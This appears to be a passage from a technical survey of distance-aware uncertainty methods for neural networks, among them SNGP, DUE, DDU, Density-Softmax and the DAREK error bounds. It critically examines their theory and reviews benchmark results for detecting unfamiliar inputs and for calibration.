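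An exact Gaussian process's mean scores also return to zero far from the data, which further reduces its confidence. Liu and colleagues use both effects to argue that SNGP's prediction becomes uniform far from the data. Their argument assumes that the network preserves distances and that the kernel values between the new input and the training data tend to zero.

### Confident examples count for less

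Because of the factor p_i(1 − p_i) in the precision matrix, training examples reduce the variance less when the model's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a hundred training examples share the same hidden vector and s = 1. If the model gives a class a probability of 0.5 for each of them, the variance of that class's score at this vector is 1/26, or about 0.04. If it gives 0.99, the variance is 0.50, and at 0.999 it is 0.91, close to the prior variance of 1.

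The better a classifier fits its training data, the less its variance may distinguish those data from unfamiliar inputs. This is because the Laplace approximation bases the variance on how sharply the likelihood changes with the weights, and once a probability is very close to 0 or 1, a small change in the score hardly affects the likelihood. In regression, every training point counts fully, and the variance in the example would be 1/101 with noise of variance 1.

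### Where a fixed number of features fails

With a finite number of features D, φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) only approximates the kernel. For two distant hidden vectors, the true kernel value is nearly zero, but the approximation has a standard deviation of about 1/√D, which is 0.03 for 1,024 features. The true value is smaller than this error at a distance of 2.7 lengthscales.

A single error of 0.03 is harmless, but the errors from many training examples can add up. As h moves outward along a typical ray, the D cosines oscillate at different speeds. The average of φφᵀ over a long stretch of the ray is I/D for s = 1, so the average variance far from the data is

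(sum of the eigenvalues of P⁻¹) / D.

Far from the training data, an exact Gaussian process would return to a variance of 1, but here the variance fluctuates around the average variance of the D weight directions. If the training data determine half of these directions almost perfectly and leave the others at their prior variance, the long-run average is about 0.5, however far away the input is.

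The lower limit on the long-run variance depends on the number of training examples N. Let a be the average of p_i(1 − p_i) for a class. The eigenvalues of P sum to about D + aN, so the long-run variance is at least about 1/(1 + aN/D). For N = 50,000 examples and D = 1,024 features, this limit is 0.67 if the typical probability is 0.99, compared with 0.02 for regression with noise of variance 1. The variance reaches the limit when the training features spread evenly over all directions, and it is then equally low near the data and far away. If the hidden vectors instead form a tight cluster, most directions stay undetermined and the variance far from the data stays close to 1.

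The mean scores do not return to zero either, because each is a sum of cosines that keep oscillating. In a one-dimensional regression, Liu and colleagues found that the random features closely imitated an exact Gaussian process but added periodic fluctuations. A more accurate kernel approximation did not meaningfully improve their networks' performance, which suggests that the approximation was not the main limit on their benchmark results. However, benchmark scores might not reveal a fault at very large distances.

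The scale of W also matters, because its standard deviation is 1/l, where l is the lengthscale. The software library *probly* (2026) uses a standard deviation of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for the much larger ImageNet, which gives lengthscales of 1 and 20. It also sets the spectral normalization bound to 6, although the distance guarantee for residual networks requires branches with a Lipschitz constant below 1. With such settings, any benefit has to come from what the network learns.

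### SNGP on images, text and DNA

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with versions that had only spectral normalization or only the Gaussian process layer. For images, they trained a Wide ResNet ten times. For text, they used BERT to sort chatbot requests into 150 categories and detect requests outside them. For DNA, a convolutional network learned ten classes of bacteria and was tested on detecting sixty classes discovered later. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

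| Training data and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| Chatbot requests, other requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
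| Known bacteria, later discoveries | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

On images, almost all the improvement came from the Gaussian process layer. Spectral normalization alone had no visible effect. Adding it to the Gaussian process layer on CIFAR-100 gave a gain from 0.835 to 0.846, which is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.02). For text, both parts helped and the combination was clearly best. This is surprising because the theorem about residual networks doesn't cover BERT's attention layers.

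Calibration followed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 0.107 for the ordinary network, 0.111 with spectral normalization, 0.034 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.030 with both. On ImageNet, spectral normalization alone raised the error from 0.032 to 0.079, while SNGP lowered it to 0.013. For chatbot requests, each part alone raised the error from 0.024 (to 0.037 and 0.075), but together they lowered it to 0.014. SNGP's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary network's in all the image and text tasks.

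The image results used the largest class probability as the uncertainty score, not the variance v. The AUROC therefore depends on the sizes of the class scores as well as on the variance, so a better AUROC is only indirect evidence that the variance increases with distance. With a different uncertainty score, computed from the class scores, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose to 0.984.

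SNGP models can also be combined in an ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a single SNGP model does not capture uncertainty about which of several possible solutions training could have reached. Ensembles capture some of this uncertainty. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of ten SNGP models had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.092 for an ordinary ensemble.

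Combining SNGP with deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout does not always improve every measure, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. In their tables, adding dropout to SNGP on CIFAR-100 raised the calibration error on clean images from 0.030 to 0.128, and on ImageNet an ensemble of SNGP models had a calibration error of 0.039, three times that of a single model.

They also trained with AugMix, which alters training images without changing their meaning. The network with only a Gaussian process layer then reached an AUROC of 0.978 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and SNGP reached 0.976. On this task at least, augmenting the training data improved the features more than the Lipschitz constraint did.

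Later applications often adopt SNGP's theory and design. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP gave unfamiliar images a higher entropy than an ordinary ResNet-18 did. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) follows each spectrally normalized layer with batch normalization. Batch normalization multiplies each feature by a learned factor, so it can undo the bound on the layer unless that factor is also limited.

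An independent comparison is more favorable to the design as a whole. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.65 for a variant of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning on regression tasks with known true uncertainty.

### Distance to class centres

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ, measures distance more directly. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced it in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). DUQ learns a centre e_c for each class, and its certainty about class c is

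exp( −‖W_cφ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) ),

where φ is the feature map, W_c a learned matrix, n the number of coordinates after multiplying by W_c, and σ a lengthscale. The largest of these values is the model's certainty. They need not add up to 1, so an input can be far from every class, which a softmax cannot express.

Uncertainty grows by construction with distance from the nearest class centre, measured after multiplying the features by W_c. The same holds for distance in the original features only if W_c discards no directions. Distance to a centre can also differ from distance to the data. If the features of one class form two clusters, at −3 and 3, and the centre is at 0, uncertainty is lowest in the empty gap between them. Training discourages this by pulling the features of each class towards its centre, but this also discards differences within the class.

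DUQ uses a gradient penalty to discourage collapse, but the penalty does not guarantee a lower bound on distances in the input space. Liu and colleagues report that it can make training deep residual networks unstable and that it restricts the networks too much on harder tasks. In their tests, a network with the penalty and a Gaussian process layer had an AUROC of 0.777 for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers, below the ordinary network's 0.799. They used the Gaussian process layer in place of DUQ's class centres because the centres were hard to train with many classes, so the result concerns the penalty more than DUQ itself.

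### Inducing points

Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation, or DUE, keeps a Gaussian process on spectrally normalized features but approximates it differently. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues describe it in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). Instead of random cosines, DUE uses m learned inducing points in the feature space. The model keeps a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at these points, with covariance S. If K is the matrix of kernel values between the inducing points and c the vector of kernel values between them and a new input, the variance is

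k(φ(x), φ(x)) − cᵀK⁻¹c + cᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹c.

With a kernel such as the Gaussian, c tends to zero and the variance approaches its prior value as φ(x) moves many lengthscales away from every inducing point. DUE therefore avoids the long-range fluctuations of random cosines.

In a Gaussian process with inducing points, the predictive variance depends on distance to the inducing points rather than to the training examples. It can therefore be high even near training data if no inducing point is close by. The placement of the inducing points can also affect the mean. In the one-dimensional regression of Liu and colleagues, a Gaussian process with inducing points predicted negative values away from the data instead of returning to its prior mean of zero.

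As with SNGP, the guarantee holds in the feature space and extends to inputs only if the features have not collapsed.

### Feature densities

One can also leave the classifier's output layer alone and ask how common an input's features were during training. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues do this with Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2021). After training a classifier with spectral normalization, they fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The density of their mixture,

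q(φ) = Σ π_c N(φ; μ_c, Σ_c),

measures epistemic uncertainty, where π_c is the share of class c in the training data. A low density means high uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities measures ambiguity between classes.

The negative log of this density has no upper limit, unlike a Gaussian process variance. With one class and one feature of standard deviation 1, it is 0.9 at the mean, 5.4 at a distance of 3 and 451 at a distance of 30. It can therefore rank inputs that are all far away. The density falls towards zero in every direction of the feature space as long as every covariance matrix is invertible.

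The distance used in this density is scaled by the spread of the features. If a feature has a standard deviation of only 0.001 across the training data, a change of 0.01 from the mean is ten standard deviations and adds 50 to the negative log density. DDU can therefore be oversensitive in directions where the features have nearly collapsed, and it still can't detect changes in the input along directions where they have collapsed completely. DDU also leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a user who looks only at those can still see 99% confidence on an unfamiliar input.

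Density-Softmax, by Bui and Liu (2024), feeds the density back into the prediction. It uses a normalising flow, a network that models a probability density, to estimate a density q from the features, and then computes

softmax( q(φ(x)) · z ),

where z is the vector of class scores. If q tends to zero faster than the scores grow, the probabilities become equal. In the ten-class example with a lead of 5, a factor of 0.5 lowers the confidence from 94% to 58%, and a factor of 0.1 lowers it to 15%. Bui and Liu state that the method is distance-aware in the feature space and solves the minimax problem. The latter requires the density to indicate correctly whether an input belongs to the training domain.

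Raw densities work poorly as multipliers for the scores in high dimensions. If 640 features are independent standard normal variables, the density at a typical training example is e³²⁰ times lower than at the peak. Multiplying the scores by the density relative to its peak would make nearly every prediction uniform, even on the training data. The density therefore has to be rescaled, and the rescaling determines how quickly confidence declines.

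DAEDL, the density-aware classifier of Yoon and Kim, converts the log density into a factor s between 0 and 1. It is an evidential model, which predicts a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities instead of one set of probabilities. Its parameters are α_c = exp(s·z_c), and the average prediction is

α_c / (α₁ + … + α_C) = softmax(s·z)_c.

This has the same form as Density-Softmax. When s reaches zero, all the parameters equal 1 and every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. But s comes from the features, so any guarantee for either method applies only in the feature space.

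### Bayesian heads on vision transformers

Recent work attaches uncertainty methods to large pretrained networks, which would take a lot of computation to retrain with constraints on every layer. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (Schäfer, Kälber et al., 2026) replaces the output layer of a vision transformer with two layers whose weights have Gaussian distributions. Spectral normalization rescales both the means and the standard deviations of these weights, so the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The spread of predictions across fifty random draws of the weights measures uncertainty.

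The researchers call the resulting model bi-Lipschitz-constrained but acknowledge enforcing only the head's upper bound. For the lower bound, they assume that pretraining has kept the transformer from collapsing its inputs. They also argue that the spread of the predictions increases with distance from the training data, partly because the upper bound limits how fast the variance of the scores grows, but such a limit cannot make uncertainty rise.

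The form of the head would also prevent distance-aware uncertainty, even if the transformer below it preserved distances perfectly. The head computes W₂ ReLU(W₁φ) without bias terms, so multiplying the features by a positive number α multiplies every score by α. As α grows, the most probable class under each draw of the weights stays the same and its probability tends to 1. The spread between draws therefore approaches a fixed value, as in an ensemble of ReLU classifiers.

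The experiments tested robustness to mislabeled and corrupted images instead. Schäfer and colleagues used four collections of medical and industrial images and swapped up to 15% of the labels between similar-looking images. At 15%, average accuracy was 91.2% with the constrained head, 90.7% with the same head without spectral normalization and 90.5% with a standard vision transformer. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which were two to three percentage points. On corrupted images, the two Bayesian heads had nearly the same accuracy and confidence, but the constrained head's uncertainty varied much less between runs and data sets.

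An explicit measure of distance, based on each image's ten nearest neighbours in the features of another pretrained network, was better at finding the swapped labels than the head's uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.84. Combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.94.

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) places the Gaussian process inside the transformer and approximates its attention kernel with random Fourier features. In one test, the researchers added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a bird image. Uncertainty rose mainly around those patches, whether they were on the bird or in the background. The test shows that the method responds locally to unusual input, but not that its uncertainty keeps rising with distance.

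### Analytic output layers for regression

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* uses a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights and computes all averages over it with formulas instead of random sampling. The method predicts either a set of quantiles or a histogram. This helps when the outcome has several likely values, such as the watch time of a video that people tend either to skip or to finish. A single Gaussian prediction would centre on a watch time between those two, which rarely occurs.

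The researchers tested it on two short-video datasets and one dataset of Uber rides. The table gives results for WeChat videos and the Uber rides. Lower is better in every column.

| Output layer | WeChat, negative log-likelihood | Uber, negative log-likelihood | Uber, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP with Gaussian predictions | 2.273 | 1.875 | 0.034 |
| Histogram, fixed weights | 1.920 | 2.533 | 0.080 |
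| Histogram with SNGP | 1.938 | 1.789 | 0.009 |
| Histogram, Gaussian weights | 1.919 | 1.784 | 0.007 |
| Quantiles, Gaussian weights | 1.962 | 1.783 | 0.008 |

For WeChat, nearly all of the improvement over SNGP comes from the histogram, since fixed weights did about as well as Gaussian ones. For Uber, where data are sparse, uncertainty in the last layer helped a lot, but SNGP provided almost as much of that benefit as the new method.

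The researchers prove that the epistemic variance of bi-Lipschitz networks grows far from the data, and they describe this growth as a safety net for unfamiliar inputs. In the quantile version, the combined predictive distribution widens as the variance grows. The histogram version divides its mean scores by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the epistemic variance. Far along a ray, the mean scores of a ReLU network usually grow as fast as s, so the histogram tends to a fixed shape that may not be uniform. The guarantee is therefore stronger for the variance than for the predicted probabilities.

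The researchers also checked that the variance reflects a lack of data. On WeChat, it was highest for users with fewer than 20 recorded interactions and fell as users' histories grew. They then used the variance to choose which examples to label. On the other video collection, choosing by epistemic variance plus a fifth of the noise variance gave a negative log-likelihood of 1.742 with 70% of the labels. Random choice with 43% more examples gave 1.750, and epistemic variance alone gave 1.766.

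### Large language models

The SNGP result on chatbot requests comes from BERT, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Several newer methods estimate uncertainty in large language models without measuring distance. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) provides trained uncertainty heads for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2. According to *Gaokerena* (2026), such a head uses the language model's attention patterns and token probabilities to predict whether each claim in an answer has factual support. It learns from claims already labelled as supported or fabricated. The head does not compare a new text with the training texts, so it may itself be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects.

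*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) has a closer mathematical connection to Gaussian processes. LoRA adapts a language model by adding a product of two small matrices to each chosen weight matrix. *Bayesian-LoRA* uses the similarity between this product and a formula for Gaussian processes with inducing points to put a probability distribution over the added weights. The method aims to improve calibration after fine-tuning, and it increases training time by a factor of about 1.2. The similarity in how the formulas factorise the weights does not by itself make uncertainty grow with the distance between a new text and the fine-tuning data.

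## Error bounds that contain distance by construction

SNGP and similar output layers respond to distances between features. One can instead bound a model's error directly by the distance between inputs. Suppose that the true function f and the model g both have Lipschitz constant L. Let τ be the training input nearest to x, d its distance from x, and e the model's error at τ. Going from f(x) to f(τ), then to g(τ), then to g(x) gives

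|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ Ld + e + Ld = e + 2Ld.

With L = 3 and e = 0.2, the error is at most 0.8 at a distance of 0.1, 3.2 at 0.5 and 60.2 at 10. The bound grows without limit with distance, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel, and it requires no derivatives.

A model built for the purpose can at least halve the distance term. If the observations yᵢ at xᵢ are noise-free, the true function must lie between

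lower(x) = max over i of ( yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ) and upper(x) = min over i of ( yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ).

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that predicting the midpoint gives the smallest possible worst-case error, which is half the gap. *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026) uses the same construction in a software package.

For example, if L = 3 and the observations are 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, the true value at x = 1 lies between −1 and 3. Predicting 1 therefore gives an error of at most 2, whereas 2Ld is 6. If the second observation were 6, the function would have to rise at its maximum rate between the two points, and the error at x = 1 would be zero. At x = 2.5, which is closer to the data, the error could be as large as 1.5. The tighter bound therefore depends on the outputs and does not always increase with distance to the nearest observation.

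### The constant has to be assumed

Finite data can give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) estimates L as the smallest constant consistent with the data, which for noise-free observations is the steepest slope between any two of them. The true constant may be far larger, because the function could have a narrow spike between observations.

Noise causes the opposite problem by inflating the estimated Lipschitz constant. If two inputs are 0.001 apart and noise makes their observed outputs differ by 0.1, the estimated slope is 100. If the noise never exceeds ε, one can subtract 2ε from each output difference before computing the slope, but *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) notes that ε is generally unknown and that setting it too high can harm the predictions.

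Ataei and colleagues tested how underestimating L affects the error bounds when a model learns 10cos(x) from noisy data. With their full estimate of L, 1.5% of test values fell outside the bounds, which they attribute to the noise. With half that estimate, 6.6% fell outside, and with a tenth of it, 44.5% did. The model's prediction error hardly changed, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

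### Higher-order bounds for splines

Close to the data, a limit on higher derivatives can give a much smaller bound than 2Ld. DAREK, the method in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, uses such a limit for spline networks, in which every connection applies its own learned function of one variable. The polynomial pieces of each function join at points called knots, which DAREK takes from the training inputs.

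The k-th-order Lipschitz constant of a function is the Lipschitz constant of its (k − 1)-th derivative. Let M be the constant of order k + 1. If a polynomial of degree k matches the function at k + 1 knots near x, its error at x is at most

M/(k + 1)! · |x − τ₁| · |x − τ₂| · … · |x − τ_(k+1)|.

This sharpens the classical formula that Karvonen and Oates used to show that the variance under a Gaussian kernel can vanish far from the data. The degree grows with the number of observations in their proof, but DAREK keeps it fixed, usually at 3.

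The table compares the two bounds for a cubic polynomial through knots at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with M = 1 and L = 1.

| Input x | Distance to nearest knot | Interpolation bound | Simple bound, 2Ld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 13 | 10 | 715 | 20 |

Ataei and colleagues use whichever bound is smaller. The simple bound requires that the model also have Lipschitz constant L. A cubic becomes arbitrarily steep beyond its last knot, so the model needs a separate constraint there.

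Here a smoothness assumption does give a bound that grows with distance, because it includes a known constant, M. Knowing only that a function has four continuous derivatives would not give a numerical bound. For sin(1000x), M is 10¹², and the interpolation bound at x = 1.5 would be about 2 × 10¹⁰.

Between two neighbouring knots, the bound rises from zero to a single peak, which need not be halfway, then falls back to zero. In the example, the peak between the knots at 0 and 1 is at 0.38, so from there to 0.5 the bound falls while x is still moving away from its nearest knot. Ataei and colleagues switch the "nearest" knot at the peak instead of the midpoint, so their guarantee does not strictly hold for ordinary distance.

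A trained spline usually misses the data slightly, even at the knots. One version of DAREK therefore adds to the interpolation bound a straight line joining the absolute errors at neighbouring knots. The researchers argue that this preserves distance-awareness, but their proof treats the slope of the interpolation bound as infinite at the knots, when it is finite. Suppose the errors in the example are 0.3 at x = 1 and 0.1 at x = 2. The total bound then falls from 0.30 at x = 1 to 0.22 at x = 1.5, although the distance to the nearest knot grows. The lower value is reasonable because the model is more accurate at x = 2, but it violates the definition of distance-awareness.

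### Errors that pass through layers

Suppose the true function is h(g(x)) and the network computes ĥ(ĝ(x)). If u_g and u_h bound the errors of the two layers, then

|h(g(x)) − ĥ(ĝ(x))| ≤ u_h(ĝ(x)) + L_h · u_g(x),

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. In deeper networks, the constants of all later layers multiply an early error. An error of 0.01 in the first layer can become 1.25 after three more layers with a constant of 5 each.

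The true function has no layers and can be split into g and h in infinitely many ways, so DAREK has to divide the assumed constants among the layers by a rule of thumb. Ataei and colleagues tried five rules on four functions, one of them discontinuous, while ignoring the errors at the knots. With equal division, between 13% and 47% of the true values fell outside the bounds. Giving every layer the full constant reduced this to between 0.4% and 7.4% but made the bounds very wide. With equal division and the knot errors included, the share was at most 3.7%. These results are good for a heuristic, but a deterministic guarantee would allow no true values outside the bounds.

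### K-DAREK

K-DAREK, from *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, reduces the dependence on that division. It passes each input coordinate through its own small network with spectral normalization, adds up the resulting feature vectors and applies one layer of splines. There are only two blocks, so the error bound is

(spline error) + (Lipschitz constant of the spline block) × (error of the first block).

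The total error bound can be tighter than 2Ld because it uses the higher-order bound for the spline error. For the first block, K-DAREK uses the Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest knot in each coordinate, which is half of what the argument behind the simple bound would give. The bound's validity therefore depends more on the tests than the word "guarantee" suggests.

In one test, Ataei and colleagues gave each neural method about 200 parameters and 1,000 examples of cos(x). The error bound for the probabilistic methods was three standard deviations.

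| Method | Mean squared error | Values outside the bound | Average bound | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.002 | 36.4% | 0.02 | 115 s | 912 ms |
| SNGP | 0.019 | 3.7% | 0.41 | 44 s | 11 ms |
| DUE | 0.036 | 0% | 1.52 | 186 s | 63 ms |
| DAREK, two layers | 0.009 | 0.1% | 4.09 | 80 s | 144 ms |
| K-DAREK | 0.001 | 0% | 2.07 | 92 s | 220 ms |

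K-DAREK was the most accurate and had no violations, but its average bound of 2.07 was very loose. The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so predicting 0 everywhere with a bound of 1 would also produce no violations. Parallel processing reduced K-DAREK's prediction time to 23 ms.

Controlling the Lipschitz constant matters for the width of the bound. In a test on 10cos(x), removing spectral normalization hardly changed accuracy, but the average bound grew from 10 to 2,379.

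The experiments also used six real data sets, including concrete strength and wine quality. With all the numerical inputs, K-DAREK's error bounds had no violations on five data sets and a violation rate of 0.75% on the sixth. The exact Gaussian process had violation rates between 0.05% and 1.7%, but its prediction errors were smaller than K-DAREK's on all six. DUE's violation rate was at least 24% on every data set. When an exact Gaussian process is feasible to compute, using K-DAREK instead gives slightly better coverage but less accurate predictions.

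### Zero error where there are no data

In September 2026, Ataei and colleagues reported a failure in DAREK's bound for inputs with several coordinates. The first layer treats each coordinate separately, so its interpolation bound is a sum of one-variable terms. Each term is zero when its coordinate matches that of any knot, so the sum is zero when every coordinate has a match, even if the matches come from different knots.

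With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the bound is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), because each coordinate of these points matches the same coordinate of some knot. Both points are 2 away from the nearest real knot. The researchers call such points fictitious knots. A set of m knots in n dimensions can produce a grid of mⁿ points, of which only m are real. Five knots in two dimensions give 20 fictitious knots, and 15 knots in a hundred dimensions give about 10¹¹⁷.

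With straight-line pieces and second derivatives of at most 1, the bound is not distance-aware along the path from (−1, 0) to (−1, 2). It rises from 0 to 0.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0, while the distance to the nearest knot rises steadily from 0 to 2.

The bound can also be wrong at a fictitious knot. The functions x₂ and x₁ + 1 both equal 0 at (−1, 0) and 2 at (1, 2), so observations at these two points cannot distinguish them. At the fictitious knot (−1, 2), however, x₂ equals 2 and x₁ + 1 equals 0. If the model has learned one function and the other is the true one, its error there is 2, even though the interpolation bound and the observed errors at the knots are all zero. DAREK's theorem avoids this contradiction by assuming that the true value of each one-variable function is known at the knots, but the data do not determine these values.

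K-DAREK's first block has the same weakness because it also measures distance one coordinate at a time. But its spline block works on the summed features, which usually differ between a fictitious knot and the real knots, so the total bound need not be zero at the fictitious knot.

### The drainage correction

Ataei and colleagues propose raising the bound with a ramp,

u_d(x) = η · d(x)/Δ,

where d(x) is the distance to the nearest real knot, Δ the distance from that knot to its nearest fictitious knot, and η a gain that the user chooses. Within a small box around the real knot, which extends ε in each coordinate, the original bound u stays in place. Elsewhere, the corrected value is the larger of u and u_d. They call this drainage because the uncertainty then slopes down towards real data from every point, with no false low points in between. It requires no retraining and little extra computation.

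Their theorem states that this restores distance-awareness if ε is less than half the smallest gap between neighbouring knots on any axis and

η ≥ Δ · U_max/ε,

where U_max is the largest value of u in the region closest to that knot. For cubic splines, ε must also be smaller than the distance from a knot to the peak of the interpolation bound, which the stated condition does not ensure.

In the example with two knots, Δ = 2 and U_max = 1 within the square the knots span. With ε = 0.5, the gain must be at least 4, so the corrected uncertainty at the fictitious knots is at least 4, or four times the original bound's maximum in the square. When η meets the condition, u_d is at least as large as u everywhere outside the boxes, so the corrected uncertainty there is a multiple of distance.

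The researchers describe drainage as a practical heuristic. The correction never lowers the bound, so it cannot invalidate a valid one. But they do not derive the ramp from a limit on the model's error, so it may not be large enough where the original bound was too small. Their analysis also covers only the first layer. They suggest replacing the ramp with a Lipschitz bound anchored at the real knots, which would bring the method back close to e + 2Ld.

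### Sampled distance-awareness before and after

Ataei and colleagues tested the correction with SDA, the share of test points at which uncertainty does not fall in the direction away from the nearest knot. One test used the function sin(x₁)cos(x₂) on a square, with 1,000 training points and five knots. The other task was to locate faces in celebrity photographs, each of which the researchers had reduced to 100 numbers.

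| Method | Two-dimensional function | 100-dimensional faces |
|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| DAREK, one layer, with drainage | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| DAREK, two layers | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| DAREK, two layers, with drainage | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Ensembles | 45% and 53% | 52% and 50% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |

The paper summarises the improvement as a rise from about 85% to 98–99%, but the 85% applies only to the two-dimensional test. On the faces, DAREK already scored about 96%, even though nearly all its apparent knots were fictitious. Few test points fall close enough to a fictitious knot to reveal the failure, so the average can be high despite a severe local error.

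Drainage was almost certain to score well, because SDA checks whether uncertainty rises with distance to the nearest knot, and the ramp is proportional to that distance. Using the distance alone as the uncertainty, without any model, would score 100%. The scores confirm that the correction removes the false low points, but they do not show whether the error bars are a sensible size.

An earlier comparison on the same face task, by Ataei and colleagues, included more methods and varied the number of image features.

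| Method | 2 features | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 67.6% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| K-DAREK | 72.6% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| SNGP | 62.8% | 90.2% | 55.3% |
| DUE | 68.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers suspect that DAREK and K-DAREK score higher in high dimensions because the data become sparser, but they have no rigorous explanation.

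The approximate Gaussian process's perfect scores should also be interpreted cautiously. Its prediction error was 0.137 and its overlap with the true face boxes was 0.447 at every setting from 5 to 200 features, and neither changed with features from a pretrained network. It was probably predicting the same box for every photograph. If its variance was also constant, that alone would explain the perfect SDA.

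## How distance-awareness is tested and what the tests have found

SDA compares uncertainty with a stated distance, but most published evidence is less direct. Researchers plot uncertainty on toy problems, measure how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar data sets, or check how it changes as they gradually corrupt images. A few also search for the inputs where the uncertainty estimates fail worst.

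### Toy problems

With two input coordinates, one can plot uncertainty over the whole plane and see where it rises. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, made such plots for the two crescents that Liu and colleagues used, and for a second problem with two ovals. One of their measures of uncertainty was

u = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the probability of one of the two classes. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. On the ovals, SNGP was the only existing method in the comparison whose uncertainty responded to distance, but about half of the OOD points still had an uncertainty of 0.0. Density-Softmax gave all of them 1.0. Bui and Liu were comparing SNGP with their own method, and SNGP's result depends on settings such as its amplitude and lengthscale, so other researchers might get a better result from it.

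Testing with a single cluster of unfamiliar points can give a misleading result, because u is also high along the boundary between the classes. For example, the linear classifier with w = (2, 0), whose training data lie near (−2, 0) and (2, 0), gives an uncertainty of about 1 to unfamiliar points near (0, 100) but 0.04 to points near (2, 100). It would therefore pass a test that used only the first cluster and fail one that used only the second.

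A common toy problem for regression has two clusters of training inputs with a gap between them. The gap matters because some models, such as Bayesian linear regression, can be least uncertain in the middle of it.

The same kernel can also pass this test when the data are sparse and fail it when they are dense. For a noise-free Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel and clusters six lengthscales apart, the variance in the middle is 0.9998 with one observation on each side. With twenty observations packed tightly on each side, it is at most about 0.001, because even one such cluster reduces it that far.

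### Detecting unfamiliar data sets

A model can have a high AUROC for OOD detection even if its uncertainty does not rise with distance, because AUROC only measures how well the uncertainty separates two data sets. If uncertainty were 0.1 on every familiar image and 0.2 on every unfamiliar one, the AUROC would be 1, but the uncertainty would be the same for slightly and extremely unfamiliar images.

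A model can also score lower because its uncertainty follows distance faithfully. In CIFAR-10, pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two photographs are typically about 20 apart in Euclidean distance. A plain image of the average colour is about 14 from a typical photograph. A model whose uncertainty followed average pixel distance would therefore be less uncertain about this blank image than about most new photographs from CIFAR-10.

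The choice of unfamiliar data also affects which method looks best. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three other datasets. Two of the methods, MIR and DCU, do not constrain distances. MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, and DCU trains it to recognise altered copies of the same image. Both then use the density of the features to measure uncertainty, as DDU does. The table gives the AUROC.

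| Method | STL-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| DUQ | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| SNGP | 0.726 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DDU | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.921 |

The ensemble was best on STL-10 and second worst on CIFAR-100. Nine of the ten classes in STL-10 are also in CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether a good model should be very uncertain about those images.

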